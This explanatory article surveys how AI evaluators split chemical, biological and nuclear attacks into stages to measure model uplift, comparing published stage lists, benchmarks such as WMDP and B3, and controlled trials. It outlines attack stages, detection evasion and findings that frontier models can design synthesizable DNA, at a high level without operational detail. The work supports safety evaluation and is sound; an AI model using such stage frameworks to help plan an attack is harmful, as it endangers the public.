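# Dividing a weapons attack into stages to evaluate AI risk

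## What it means to divide a weapons attack into stages

AI developers and government institutes test new models to learn whether they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A common method is to divide the attack into stages and test the model on each one. A threat chain is the ordered set of stages an attacker must complete, from the first idea to the harm. A stage is one major part of that chain, such as acquiring the material. Within each stage, the evaluator picks tasks, which are specific pieces of work that a model, or a person using it, can attempt and that an expert can grade. Much of the published work concerns biological weapons.

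Evaluators divide an attack into stages because they cannot test a whole one. A complete trial would produce a weapon, and even a partial one could do serious damage if something went wrong in the laboratory. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, argues that researchers should not create agents they expect to be highly pathogenic just to learn how well an AI tool predicts pathogenicity. So evaluators replace the question "could this model help build a weapon?" with smaller ones, such as whether people with the model answer questions about a given stage better than people without it.

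OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 100 people worked on such tasks with or without the model GPT-4. It gives two reasons for dividing the work. First, separate tasks have correct answers, so experts can write an objective marking scheme, which is much harder for an open-ended exercise in planning an attack. Second, results by stage show where in the process a model helps. The drawback is that someone still has to combine the answers, and good marks on five separate tasks do not by themselves amount to an attack.

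### The five stages and the basic terms

OpenAI's list has five stages. In ideation, the attacker plans to cause harm and chooses a kind of weapon. Acquisition means obtaining the agent and whatever else the plan requires. Magnification means growing a small amount of a biological agent into a larger amount. This stage has no exact counterpart for chemical or radiological weapons, because their agents don't grow. In formulation, the attacker prepares the agent so that it stays stable and suits the intended release. Release means using the weapon against a target. Walsh uses nearly the same stages but calls the last three production, weaponization and delivery. His weaponization is somewhat broader than formulation because it includes joining the agent to a delivery device.

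At each stage, evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources, in practice mostly the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews an early exercise by Soice and colleagues in which small groups of students used chatbots to gather information for an attack. No group worked with the internet alone for comparison, so the exercise could show that the chatbots supplied information, but not that they added anything to what a search engine would have found.

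Many evaluators worry most about novices, people with little or no training in the relevant science, but studies define the term differently. Soice's students had no scientific training, whereas OpenAI's student group had taken at least one university course in biology and was more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. A result for "novices" in one study may therefore not apply to those in another.

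Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing, such as sensing when a routine procedure is going wrong. A written test can assess only the part of that skill that people can put into words, even when graders score answers for tacit information, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI also says that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

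An information hazard is harm that could follow from publishing true information. How serious it is depends on who might use the information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* gives nuclear weapons as an extreme case, because only large, state-like actors could build them even with perfect knowledge. At the other extreme, one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Evaluators can also create information hazards, because a good set of test questions with model answers is a partial guide to the subject. OpenAI withheld the full task list and marking schemes for its trial. It also based each task on a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers to make one weapon, and it limited the number of participants because every repetition of the trial exposes a new group of people to the material.

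### From the kill chain to the biorisk chain

The idea of an attack as a chain is older than the concern about AI. It comes from the military "kill chain", which computer security specialists borrowed. The defence company Lockheed Martin holds the trademark on "Cyber Kill Chain". Tenable's *Identifying the Weakest Links in Cyber Kill Chains* describes the cyber version as following an intruder from reconnaissance, through delivery and remote control of the victim's system, to the intruder's final action. The chain is meant to help defenders, who can block an attack path by removing one link, preferably early in the attack.

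That reasoning holds only if every link is necessary. An intruder with two ways in can still use one after the defender closes the other. Tenable, which sells security software, acknowledges this when it compares choosing an attack path to a travelling salesman choosing a route among many cities. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* applies the defender's approach to biology. It sets out the process that leads to harm, then looks for points where policy could interrupt it. An AI evaluator relies on the same premise to judge how much a model helps the attacker. If every stage is necessary, a model that helps with one stage but leaves the attacker stuck at another has not made an attack possible.

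Walsh took the chain from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (*Health Security*, 2020), as did Peppin and colleagues. It begins earlier than OpenAI's list, with an intention that may be malicious, irresponsible or misguided. The actor turns the intention into a biological idea, the idea into data such as a genome, and the data into a live organism, then cultures and tests the organism, and finally disperses it. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, sees the chain as a specialised form of "technology readiness levels", a research-management scale on which engineers rate how far an invention has come from concept to working use.

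Sandberg and Nelson built the chain to work out whether we should worry more about the many low-resourced actors, who are each unlikely to succeed, or the few high-powered actors, who are far more capable. Their title names three types of actor: the biohacker (an amateur who does biology outside institutions), the disgruntled postdoc with professional training, and the bad government.

*Who Should We Fear More* assumes that actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. It also assumes that an actor's chance of passing any single stage follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply through the middle, and levels off near certainty for the strongest. In its model, the stages are independent, and an actor must pass all of them.

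Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each stage, a weak actor has a 30% chance, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. In a six-stage attack, the strong actor succeeds about 53% of the time and the weak actor about 0.07% of the time. The strong actor is 729 times as likely to succeed, which more than offsets the hundredfold difference in numbers, so strong actors would carry out nearly nine in ten successful attacks. If the attack had only two stages, a strong actor would be only 9 times as likely to succeed, and weak actors would carry out more than nine in ten successful attacks.

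Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern in a more general model. In it, the most likely perpetrator of a biological event is a highly powered actor, even though there are many more weak ones. As the number of necessary stages falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When the stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits what an actor can achieve. These results follow from assumptions about how power and success are distributed, and the paper does not fit the model to a record of attacks. The results are therefore better evidence of how risk depends on the stages than of how many dangerous amateurs exist.

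In his reply, Montague reads Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that biohackers and disgruntled students, as a class, pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they state nearly the opposite for a long chain of stages. Montague himself argues that one stage is vastly harder than the rest. How a new agent would spread depends mostly on the environment it enters and hardly at all on features a designer could calculate, so the developer would need slow, expensive testing under realistic conditions. He estimates that this stage is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as earlier ones, and concludes that only well-resourced actors matter. He offers no measurement to support that figure, and his argument covers only novel agents that spread by themselves and could cause a global catastrophe, not smaller attacks with known agents.

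The disagreement about actors has carried over into AI evaluation. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places most of the risk with the many poorly resourced people who would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. In a later article with Rebecca Hersman, quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson complains that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects states and terrorist groups. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the forum post concerns a future in which AI has made the chain much easier, and under the 2020 model, weaker actors become a greater threat as stages drop out. Walsh assumed in June 2024 that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a stage, but this is an empirical question whose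 answer may change, so an evaluator cannot simply assume the same of a later AI model.

### Three uses of one list

Evaluators use threat chains as checklists, scoring schemes and models of probability. The same list of five words can serve all three purposes, so it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing that the list must now meet different requirements.

Evaluators can use the chain as a checklist to find gaps in their testing. An evaluator who has written twenty questions about acquisition and none about formulation can see the omission at once. For this purpose, the list mainly needs to be broad. The stages may overlap, and their order hardly matters. OpenAI gave participants the five tasks in random order so that practice would not favour the later stages. A checklist cannot guarantee that the task chosen for a stage represents it, and OpenAI said it could not be sure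 its questions captured every aspect of the work.

A scoring scheme needs clearer boundaries between stages. Each piece of work must belong to only one stage so that participants don't earn credit for it twice, and the designer has to decide how marks combine. OpenAI's accuracy marks ran from 1 to 10 within each task, but they were not a simple sum. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no marks for the more advanced steps that depended on it, because failure at a basic step would block the rest. This rule partly treats a single task as a chain of steps. The mark is still for a written answer, and a 5 does not mean an even chance of success.

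Dividing an attack into stages has the strictest requirements when the stages are used to calculate the probability of success. The list has to include every stage that could stop the attacker and leave out those that a given attacker could skip. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds only if each is a conditional probability, the chance that the stage succeeds given that all earlier stages have succeeded, for the same attacker following the same plan. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* applies this method to cyberattacks, splitting the probability of success into the attack steps described in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The US Department of Homeland Security also built its bioterrorism risk assessment on event trees, diagrams that give a probability to each branching of events. The National Academies' *Improving the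 Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* judged such trees insufficient on their own.

In his paper, Walsh turned a scoring scheme into a probability model. He used the accuracy scores from OpenAI's trial as stand-ins for the probability of success at each stage, sampled from them 10,000 times in a simulation, and multiplied the results across the stages. The average overall probability was 0.005 for people with only the internet and 0.017 for people who also had GPT-4, more than three times as high, although OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference in the scores. Walsh presents the exercise as theoretical and notes that planning an attack is different from executing one. OpenAI had also deliberately based the five tasks on different agents. This was a sensible precaution and does no harm to a checklist, but it means that the product of the five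 numbers doesn't correspond to any attack that someone could attempt.

Walsh admits that using one chain for all scenarios oversimplifies some of them. He still thinks chains are worth having because, even then, they make people state which stages and assumptions they have in mind.

### Wider access and new threats

AI could affect a threat chain by letting more people carry out attacks that experts already understand, or by helping someone create a threat that is new or worse than existing ones. Peppin and colleagues treat these as separate threat models. They associate the first with general language models, used for access to information and planning, and the second with specialised tools trained on biological data, used to design harmful agents. This division is already blurring because language models can operate the specialised tools.

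Access mainly raises the probability that an attack succeeds, while novelty mainly raises its consequences. Walsh warns against treating probability and consequences as independent. A more dangerous agent may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success, and a more alarming outbreak may bring a stronger public health response, which limits the harm.

He also doubts that novelty deserves a separate place yet. In his view, nobody has shown that AI tools produce designs that conventional laboratory methods could never reach with enough rounds of trial and error. If both reach similar results, AI saves rounds, and therefore time and money. Published comparisons seldom measure that saving. Walsh cites a machine-learning method for designing antibodies that beat a traditional method nearly 29-fold when both had the same number of rounds. But the machine-learning method had taken more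 than twelve months to develop, and nobody checked what the traditional method could have achieved in that time.

Access is much easier to test than innovation because experts know the right answers for known threats and the internet provides a baseline. OpenAI studied access for a different reason. It judged access the more immediate risk because language models were strongest at drawing together existing information. It also graded answers for innovation, and the scores were consistently low, but participants could complete the tasks with well-known techniques and had little reason to invent anything. The low scores therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help create a new threat.

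The choice between access and novelty also affects the list of stages. Someone developing a new agent has to design it and test whether it works. Sandberg and Nelson's chain covers both activities, while OpenAI's five stages include neither as a separate stage. The first version of Walsh's *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, from January 2024, followed Sandberg and Nelson's six stages, including one for biological data and one for testing. By June, Walsh had dropped both, and his new list of five stages roughly matched OpenAI's tasks.

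## Choosing the stages: how the published lists compare

An evaluator has to decide which stages to test before writing any tasks. AI developers, research institutes and academics have published several lists of stages, but these start and stop at different points, and the same word can refer to different work. A model could therefore raise the "acquisition" score in one study and leave it unchanged in another, even though it would help an attacker just as much in both.

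### Where the lists come from

Many of the biological lists derive from the same earlier lists. Cassidy Nelson, who published the 2020 biorisk chain with Sandberg, later developed a version with Sophie Rose at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose warn that without a calibrated understanding, people may overstate the threat from AI and biology or fail to recognise it. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, also written at the Centre, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue that tools trained on biological data could help attackers at multiple steps.

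*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a chain of attack stages as a basis for writing test questions. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. In the biological chain, the attacker begins with ideation, then repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning until release.

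The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, lists six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. It cites OpenAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and WMDP as sources of similar lists. The six steps belong to a wider taxonomy that sorts evaluations by method and by domain. There are three main methods. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically. In red-team exercises, experts try to draw harmful help out of a model, often by simulating an attack. Controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have other resources. The four domains are scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and automated processes, in which the model carries out work instead of explaining it. The Forum divides only hazardous biological knowledge into the six steps.

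An appendix to the Forum's brief lists 18 public documents on biological evaluations. Twelve involve benchmarks and six involve controlled studies, with some using both. The appendix gives each document's method but not the steps it covers, so a reader can't use it to find steps that nobody has tested. The Forum says it plans next to map specific threat models onto the taxonomy to find such gaps.

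Two lists serve narrower purposes. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply a seven-step chain to ESM3, a model that designs proteins and predicts their structure, to argue that the European Union's AI Act should cover such models. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) wrote chains for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, for an Amazon trial in which people planned attacks with and without a model.

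Brady, Lee and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, also use a chain that draws on Nelson and Rose, but their 2026 report, *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, tests a single bottleneck. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a commentary on the report, they studied whether AI agents could get from a design on a computer to DNA that a laboratory machine can make. AI agents here are language models that can use software tools and work through a task over many steps.

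Because so much in these lists was borrowed from earlier ones, their agreement on the main stages is only weak evidence that those stages are the right ones. The disagreements are more informative, because they show where somebody found an earlier list unsuitable for a new purpose. In the table below, a dash means that a list has no stage for that part of an attack.

| Part of the attack | Sandberg and Nelson | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum | Li and colleagues | Qureshi and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues: chemical, biological, radiological | Gupta and colleagues: nuclear |
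|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Intention | – | – | – | Intention | – | – |
| Choosing the weapon | Idea | Ideation | Ideation | Ideation | Idea | Selection of domain, agent and target | Selection of domain, agent and target |
| Designing the agent | Data | – | Design | Design | Design | – | – |
| Obtaining materials | – | Acquisition | Acquisition | Build | Merged with other practical barriers | Acquisition | Acquisition |
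| Making the agent | Organism | Acquisition, in its published example | Build | Build | Build | Production | – |
| Making more of it | Culture and testing | Magnification | Build | Build | Build | Production | – |
| Testing and revising | Culture and testing | – | – | Test, learn | Learn | – | – |
| Preparing it for use | – | Formulation | Build | – | Weaponisation | Weaponisation, except radiological | – |
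| Moving it | – | – | – | – | – | Deployment | Transport, border crossing |
| Releasing it | Dispersal | Release | Release | Release | Release | Deployment | – |
| Avoiding detection | – | – | Acquisition, in part | Build, in part | Merged with other practical barriers | Personal protection and circumvention of defences | – |
| Increasing the social effects | – | – | Amplify | – | – | – | – |

### Where a list begins and ends

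Qureshi and colleagues keep the intention stage from Sandberg and Nelson's chain. Intention matters when estimating the number of attacks, which depends on how many people want to attack as well as how many could. It is much harder to use in a test of knowledge because there is no correct answer to grade. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying the intention, giving each participant in their trial a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a set of motives.

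The organisers of Amazon's trial also completed the first three of the biological chain's eight stages by choosing the domain, agent and target. Participants planned only the remaining five, from acquisition onwards. If a model helps mainly by steering a novice from an unrealistic plan to a feasible one, this might raise the ideation score in OpenAI's trial, but Amazon's trial could not detect it, even though choosing an agent is on its list.

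At the other end of the chain, the Frontier Model Forum adds an "amplify" step, which covers using a model to increase an attack's effect on society without changing its physical effect. The Forum's example is a social engineering campaign alongside a biological attack. The step is useful on a checklist because biologists might not otherwise think to test for this kind of help. It doesn't belong in a calculation of whether an attack succeeds, because multiplying the probabilities of all six steps would count an attack that nobody amplified as a failure, even if it killed people. The design step causes the same problem when the attacker uses a known agent and has nothing to design.

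Gupta and colleagues name several other optional steps, including enhancement of the attack, the attacker's escape, warnings, and messages afterwards. They left these out of their trial and advise other evaluators to state in advance which they include.

Their nuclear chain is unlike all the others. After the three choices, its stages are acquisition, transport, crossing an international border and personal protection. It has no production, weaponisation or deployment stage. It follows a scenario that Gupta and colleagues based on real cases, and it suits a smuggling plot well. But a result from it shows how much a model helps people plan such a plot, and has little bearing on whether the model could help someone build a nuclear device. A reader who sees only the label "nuclear uplift" could easily assume the result covers both.

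Differences between chains also complicate comparisons within a single trial. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, where participants planned four stages and did not have to cover weaponisation. A difference between two domains could come from the weapons or from the stages on which graders marked the plans, though the shorter chain may not have affected this result.

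### What a single stage can contain

The Frontier Model Forum's "build" step covers growing the agent, formulating it, and producing or synthesising a new pathogen. OpenAI separates magnification from formulation, and reports that on those two tasks in particular, GPT-4 raised students' accuracy to the experts' baseline. An evaluator who followed the Forum's list could test both tasks but report a single build score, which would not show which part of the work had become easier. That information matters when choosing a safeguard, because growing an agent and stabilising it require different skills and equipment.

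The boundaries between OpenAI's stages are also blurred. The one example it published from its acquisition task covers how to make the agent as well as how to obtain what is needed. Much of the answer would count as build on the Forum's list. Li and colleagues, by contrast, have no acquisition stage and put their questions about gaining access to materials under build.

Li and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum define "design" differently. Li and colleagues include looking up the blueprint of a hazardous agent that already exists. The Forum reserves the term for new or enhanced agents and places the retrieval of hazardous genetic sequences under acquisition. A model that was very good at finding existing data but poor at inventing anything would therefore do well on design under the first list and badly under the second.

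An evaluator could report the bottleneck that Brady, Lee and colleagues tested under acquisition, design or build, depending on the list of stages. Their title calls the work "acquisition", the agents did it by designing something on a computer, and the output is an ingredient for building. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* reports that models released before GPT-5 consistently made an error that would have ruined the result, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every marking criterion. The team also had one design, for a harmless fluorescent protein, made in a laboratory, and it worked.

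OpenAI's list has no design stage, which was reasonable for a study of access to known threats but leaves no place for a growing area of research. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), from the same RAND team, note in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that few benchmarks examine whether language-model agents can choose and run specialised biological software. They tested seven models. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which tool suits a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic workflow. Most could also operate two tools, one of them ESM3, though not with perfect consistency. None of these results would change any of OpenAI's five scores, so an evaluator who used that list alone would have no warning as agents began to give non-specialists access to design tools.

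Avoiding detection is difficult to assign to one stage because the authorities might discover a plot while the attacker is buying materials, working in a laboratory or travelling. OpenAI has no stage for it, although one of its published example marking criteria, for innovation in the acquisition task, concerns getting past suppliers' checks. The Frontier Model Forum also includes some kinds of evasion in acquisition. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain combines obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and escaping notice in a single step, though each is a serious obstacle.

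Gupta and colleagues handle the problem best, because they treat detection in two ways. Their chemical, biological and radiological chains end with a stage for personal protection and getting round defences. Experts in security operations also estimate how likely the authorities are to stop the plot at each stage. An evaluator could also score any other requirement that runs through the whole attack, such as money or secrecy, at each stage instead of assigning it to one.

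The way a list divides the work can also make the same finding sound more or less alarming. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of their seven steps easier: design, build, learn and weaponisation. On the Forum's list, those four would fall under only two of six steps, design and build. OpenAI's list has no stage for design or learning, and the other two steps would probably fall under formulation and either acquisition or magnification, two of its five stages.

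The number of steps eased matters to Qureshi and colleagues' argument. They take Peppin and colleagues' earlier review to mean that a biological tool would meaningfully raise the risk only if it affected the whole chain by itself. They reply that in Sandberg and Nelson's model, easing several steps has much the same effect as shortening the chain. This is a fair reading of the model, but it gives no reason to treat four eased steps as twice as serious as two, particularly if the hardest step is not among them. The ratings are also subjective. Qureshi and colleagues rated each step "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely", using terms from a British government scale for intelligence assessments, and say they did not check the ratings by measurement.

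### Straight lines and loops

Most of the lists run in a straight line, so the attacker either passes a stage and moves on or fails and stops. The loop in WMDP is closer to laboratory work, where someone makes a first version, tests it, learns why it falls short and changes the design. WMDP uses a loop only for biology. Its cyberattack list has four stages in a line: reconnaissance, weaponisation, exploitation and post-exploitation.

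The structure of the chain, including whether it allows repeated attempts, affects which kinds of help count. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of completing a task correctly on each attempt, can tell when an attempt has failed, and learns nothing between attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 67% after five attempts and about 89% after ten. A model that only halved the time per attempt would allow ten attempts in the time of five. A test that allows one try and marks the answer would show no uplift from that model.

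Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as linear, meaning that there is a direct path from the misuse of a capable model to injury and death. Non-linear risks arise in complex systems where small failures interact, such as a global supply chain that collapses after a minor disruption. Because these terms describe how harm arises in society, a linear risk can still involve a loop in the attack stages. An attacker who repeats an experiment ten times is still on a direct path in Chin's sense, so the label doesn't support testing each stage only once.

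It is easier to include a loop in a list of stages than to measure whether a model can carry it out. Li and colleagues cover "test" and "learn" with questions about the methods scientists use to measure a virus's characteristics. Knowing those methods is necessary, but it is different from deciding what to change after a disappointing result. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge in the right sequence.

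AI agents make this gap more important. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes them as able to carry out complex workflows by themselves. Such an agent could repeat the computational part of the loop many times without a person. The Forum's older taxonomy would put this work under automated processes, the domain without the six steps, so an evaluator would have to decide separately which stages it belonged to.

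### One task, several scores

Troubleshooting a failed culture shows how a list of stages affects an evaluation's result. A person tries to grow an organism, it doesn't grow, and they ask a model what went wrong. Biologists troubleshoot cultures every day for harmless reasons, and doing so takes a good deal of tacit knowledge.

OpenAI's list puts the task under magnification. The Frontier Model Forum's list puts it under build, whose definition mentions troubleshooting the growth of a biological agent, but only if the evaluator treats the task as a test of hazardous knowledge. If the evaluator uses a harmless organism as a stand-in, which is safer, the task looks more like an evaluation of scientific reasoning. If an AI agent diagnosed and corrected the problem itself, the task would be an evaluation of automated processes. The same task could therefore fall into any of three domains, and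 in two of them it would have no stage.

In Li and colleagues' list, the task could come under build, because it concerns making the agent, or under learn, because it starts from a failure. Skill at the task might not affect a model's WMDP score at all, because the questions for the building stage concentrate on reconstructing viruses and some specialised areas of bioengineering, and those for testing concentrate on measurement. In Gupta and colleagues' biological chain, the task counts as production, which includes both small-scale work and scaling up. It has no place in their radiological or nuclear chains.

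Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scores the diagnosis and troubleshooting of biological protocols separately from hazardous biological knowledge and doesn't assign it to a stage, on the grounds that this skill could significantly lower the technical barriers to developing a weapon. This is reasonable because people have to troubleshoot when they make, grow and formulate an agent. An evaluator using a stage list has to pick one of these, which makes the skill look narrower than it is. But a general troubleshooting score doesn't show which stage has become easier.

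The choice of stages also changes the size of the result. Suppose a model raises people's scores for troubleshooting a culture by 4 points out of 10 and affects nothing else. If that is the only task in OpenAI's magnification stage, the stage's score rises by 4 points and the average over OpenAI's five stages rises by 0.8. If the Forum's build step contains that task, one on formulation and one on synthesis, all weighted equally, the build score rises by about 1.3 points and the average over six steps by about 0.2. If production in Amazon's biological chain is split equally between making the agent and scaling up, the production score rises by 2 points and the average over the five planned stages by 0.4. The largest average increase is more than three times the smallest, though the people and the model performed identically in all three cases.

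OpenAI published averages of this kind. Its headline accuracy gains, 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, are means over five tasks. Each stage had one task, so each stage counted for a fifth of the average, whether or not it accounts for a fifth of the difficulty of an attack.

### Tests for a good list

A good list of stages should cover its whole scenario, have little overlap between stages, contain only stages that evaluators can measure, and follow the order in which people do the work. None of the published lists meets all four conditions, and an evaluator sometimes has to compromise on one to meet another.

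Whether a list of stages is complete depends on the scenario, so an evaluator has to choose the scenario first. The evaluator can then write down everything that might stop the attacker and check that each item has a stage. Amazon's nuclear chain may be complete enough for a smuggling plot, but it would not be for a plot to build a device. OpenAI's five stages cover the main technical work with a known biological agent but leave out most of what police or customs officers might do to stop an attack. That omission does little harm in a study of scientific knowledge, but it would be a serious defect in an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

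To check for overlap, the evaluator can ask two experts to sort the same tasks into stages independently. If they often disagree, the stage definitions need work. Troubleshooting and the retrieval of genetic sequences are good tasks to include, because the published lists classify them differently. Using more stages doesn't necessarily help, because it creates more boundaries to disagree about and leaves fewer tasks in each stage. If sixty tasks are divided evenly, five stages get twelve tasks each, but twelve stages get only five each, and a score based on five tasks is much less reliable.

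Some stages, such as intention, are hard to measure because no answer is correct, and others are hard to measure in public because the answers are dangerous. Li and colleagues say that many aspects of release appear only in their questions about historical weapons and terrorism, and that they added nothing on releasing potential pandemic agents because the information was too sensitive. Their account of the biological questions has categories for ideation, building, testing and release, but not for design. Design and release are both on the list, but a WMDP score is not good evidence about either. An evaluator who can't test a stage should keep it on the list and report it as untested, because removing it would make the list look complete when it isn't.

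The last condition, order, matters most when success at one stage depends on what happened earlier. Gupta and colleagues place personal protection and getting round defences at the end of the chemical and biological chain, but by their own definition both are needed during production and deployment. A reader who took the chain literally would think the attacker could leave both until last. Where people go back and repeat work, the evaluator should mark the loop and say how many attempts a task allows.

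### Whether evaluators should share one list

The argument for a common list is that nobody can compare results without one. Gupta and colleagues complain that studies differ in which phases of an attack they test, how they define non-experts, what baseline they use and how they score plans. If two developers each report uplift in "acquisition", a government that wants to know which model is more worrying needs the word to mean the same thing in both reports. A shared list would also show which stages the field had neglected.

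Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security, and call for new ones built on an explicit structure of tasks. The Frontier Model Forum based its taxonomy on advice from its member companies and outside experts, and presents it as a first step towards consensus.

However, weapons differ too much for one list to fit them all. Gupta and colleagues needed three different chains for four kinds of weapon, even within a single study using one method. A list broad enough for all of them would have to use words such as "production" so loosely that the comparison would mean little. Any mistake in a common list would also affect every study that used it. If the list had no design stage, none of those studies would show models improving at design, and the agreement between them would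 look reassuring. The Forum itself expects that developers will need evaluations that fit none of its present categories.

A standard set of stages would also pose a security risk, because material published by separate groups would be easier to fit together unless the groups jointly followed OpenAI's precaution of using a different agent for each task.

The case for common definitions is stronger than the case for a common list of stages. Evaluators could keep chains that suit their own scenarios and use standard terms for the kind of work, the kind of weapon, whether the agent is known or new, and whether a person or the model does the work. Anyone could then regroup the results. If two studies published scores for each kind of task as well as totals, readers could compare them by kind of task even if one had a single build stage and the other separated magnification from formulation. Evaluators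 can publish these scores without releasing the questions. Common definitions would not remove the other differences that Gupta and colleagues describe, since two studies can define acquisition the same way and still recruit very different novices.

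## Turning each stage into tasks a model can be tested on

A stage such as production is too broad to test with a single question, so an evaluator has to break it into tasks, write questions for each task, decide how to mark the answers, and check whether a good answer would give an attacker anything that an ordinary search would not. Developers often keep this work private because the material is sensitive. The fullest public account comes from two American companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, which published three papers in December 2025 on how they built and tested a set of questions about bacterial weapons.

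### From a stage to a question

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) has five levels. Nine categories, which are roughly stages, divide into 27 elements, and the elements into 117 tasks. Each task has queries, which are things an attacker would need to find out, and each query has prompts, the exact words an evaluator gives the model. The categories and elements together make up the Bacterial Biothreat Schema. For example, testing and verification is one of four elements in the production category. A sample task is to identify which tests the attacker needs, and a sample query is how two textbook measures differ.

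This hierarchy lets an evaluator add up results by task, element or category, because a single total can mislead. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that answers only a quarter of the questions on tacit knowledge correctly. Its score of 25% would look reassuring, even though those correct answers together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. Totals can also exaggerate how much a model has learned. If twenty questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model that learns it gains twenty marks.

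Ten specialists in biology and security reviewed a draft of the schema and then listed the tasks. They pointed out so many loops and alternative routes that the team replaced the word "chain" with "schema". The team asked for tasks that were specific to biological weapons and likely to stay relevant for at least five years. The specialists then labelled each task as essential or merely helpful, as technical, operational or both, and by how much they thought AI could help with it. They also noted whether each task applied only to certain agents, aims or routes. The essential-or-helpful label is the most useful for estimating risk, because failure at a helpful task doesn't stop an attack. Ackerman and colleagues restrict the full task list to vetted users, so most readers can't see how many of the 117 tasks are essential.

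Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the queries. At least three people, including a specialist, worked on each task, and five worked on the tasks where AI seemed likely to help most. The non-specialists included graduate students of terrorism and nonproliferation, who probably ask better questions about an attack than most novices.

The writers produced 2,991 queries, about 26 per task. The researchers removed those that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside those about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate in secret. That left 1,361 queries. Excluding the general queries keeps the test focused on biology, but a biological attacker still has to communicate in secret, so an evaluator who uses only the remaining queries will miss some of the help a model could give.

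### Checking a question against ordinary search

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) turned the queries into the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3. They gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from writers working online, red-team exercises and existing question sets. They then removed duplicates, checked the rest for quality and for whether a good answer would indicate uplift, and kept 1,010.

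*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which a prompt could pass the uplift check on any of four grounds. The information might not be on the web, the question might need more analysis than a simple search could provide, the information might be available but take hours to assemble, or the search might have returned a wrong answer. These grounds imply different kinds of help, because a model that assembles available facts saves a patient attacker some hours, whereas one that supplies an unpublished fact provides something the attacker would not have found through patience alone.

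The check lets evaluators look for uplift without recruiting a comparison group. If a prompt is hard to answer by searching and the model answers it well, the model has probably added something. That inference depends on the quality of the original search, since a more skilled searcher might have found the answer. Somebody may also have published the answer since, so the prompts need rechecking periodically. The check also doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

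Many question sets ask about harmless stand-ins instead of real weapons agents to limit the information hazard. Ackerman and colleagues object that the public literature on a tightly controlled pathogen has less on laboratory work, and more on its history as a weapon, than the literature on a stand-in. If a model's knowledge reflects this difference, tests that use stand-ins could overstate its ability to produce the real agent and understate its ability to release it. B3 therefore includes real agents, and the team limits the hazard by supplying no reference answers.

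### Marking the answers

B3 has no reference answers, so it depends on expert judgement. In the pilot, 15 specialists rated a model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, likely acceptance by a user, and hazard to the public. Graders can also use a rubric written for a specific task. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, graders marked novices' plans on 14 pass-or-fail indicators, weighted by importance to success. A task-specific rubric leaves less to the graders' judgement, but it is sensitive because it lists what a successful plan contains.

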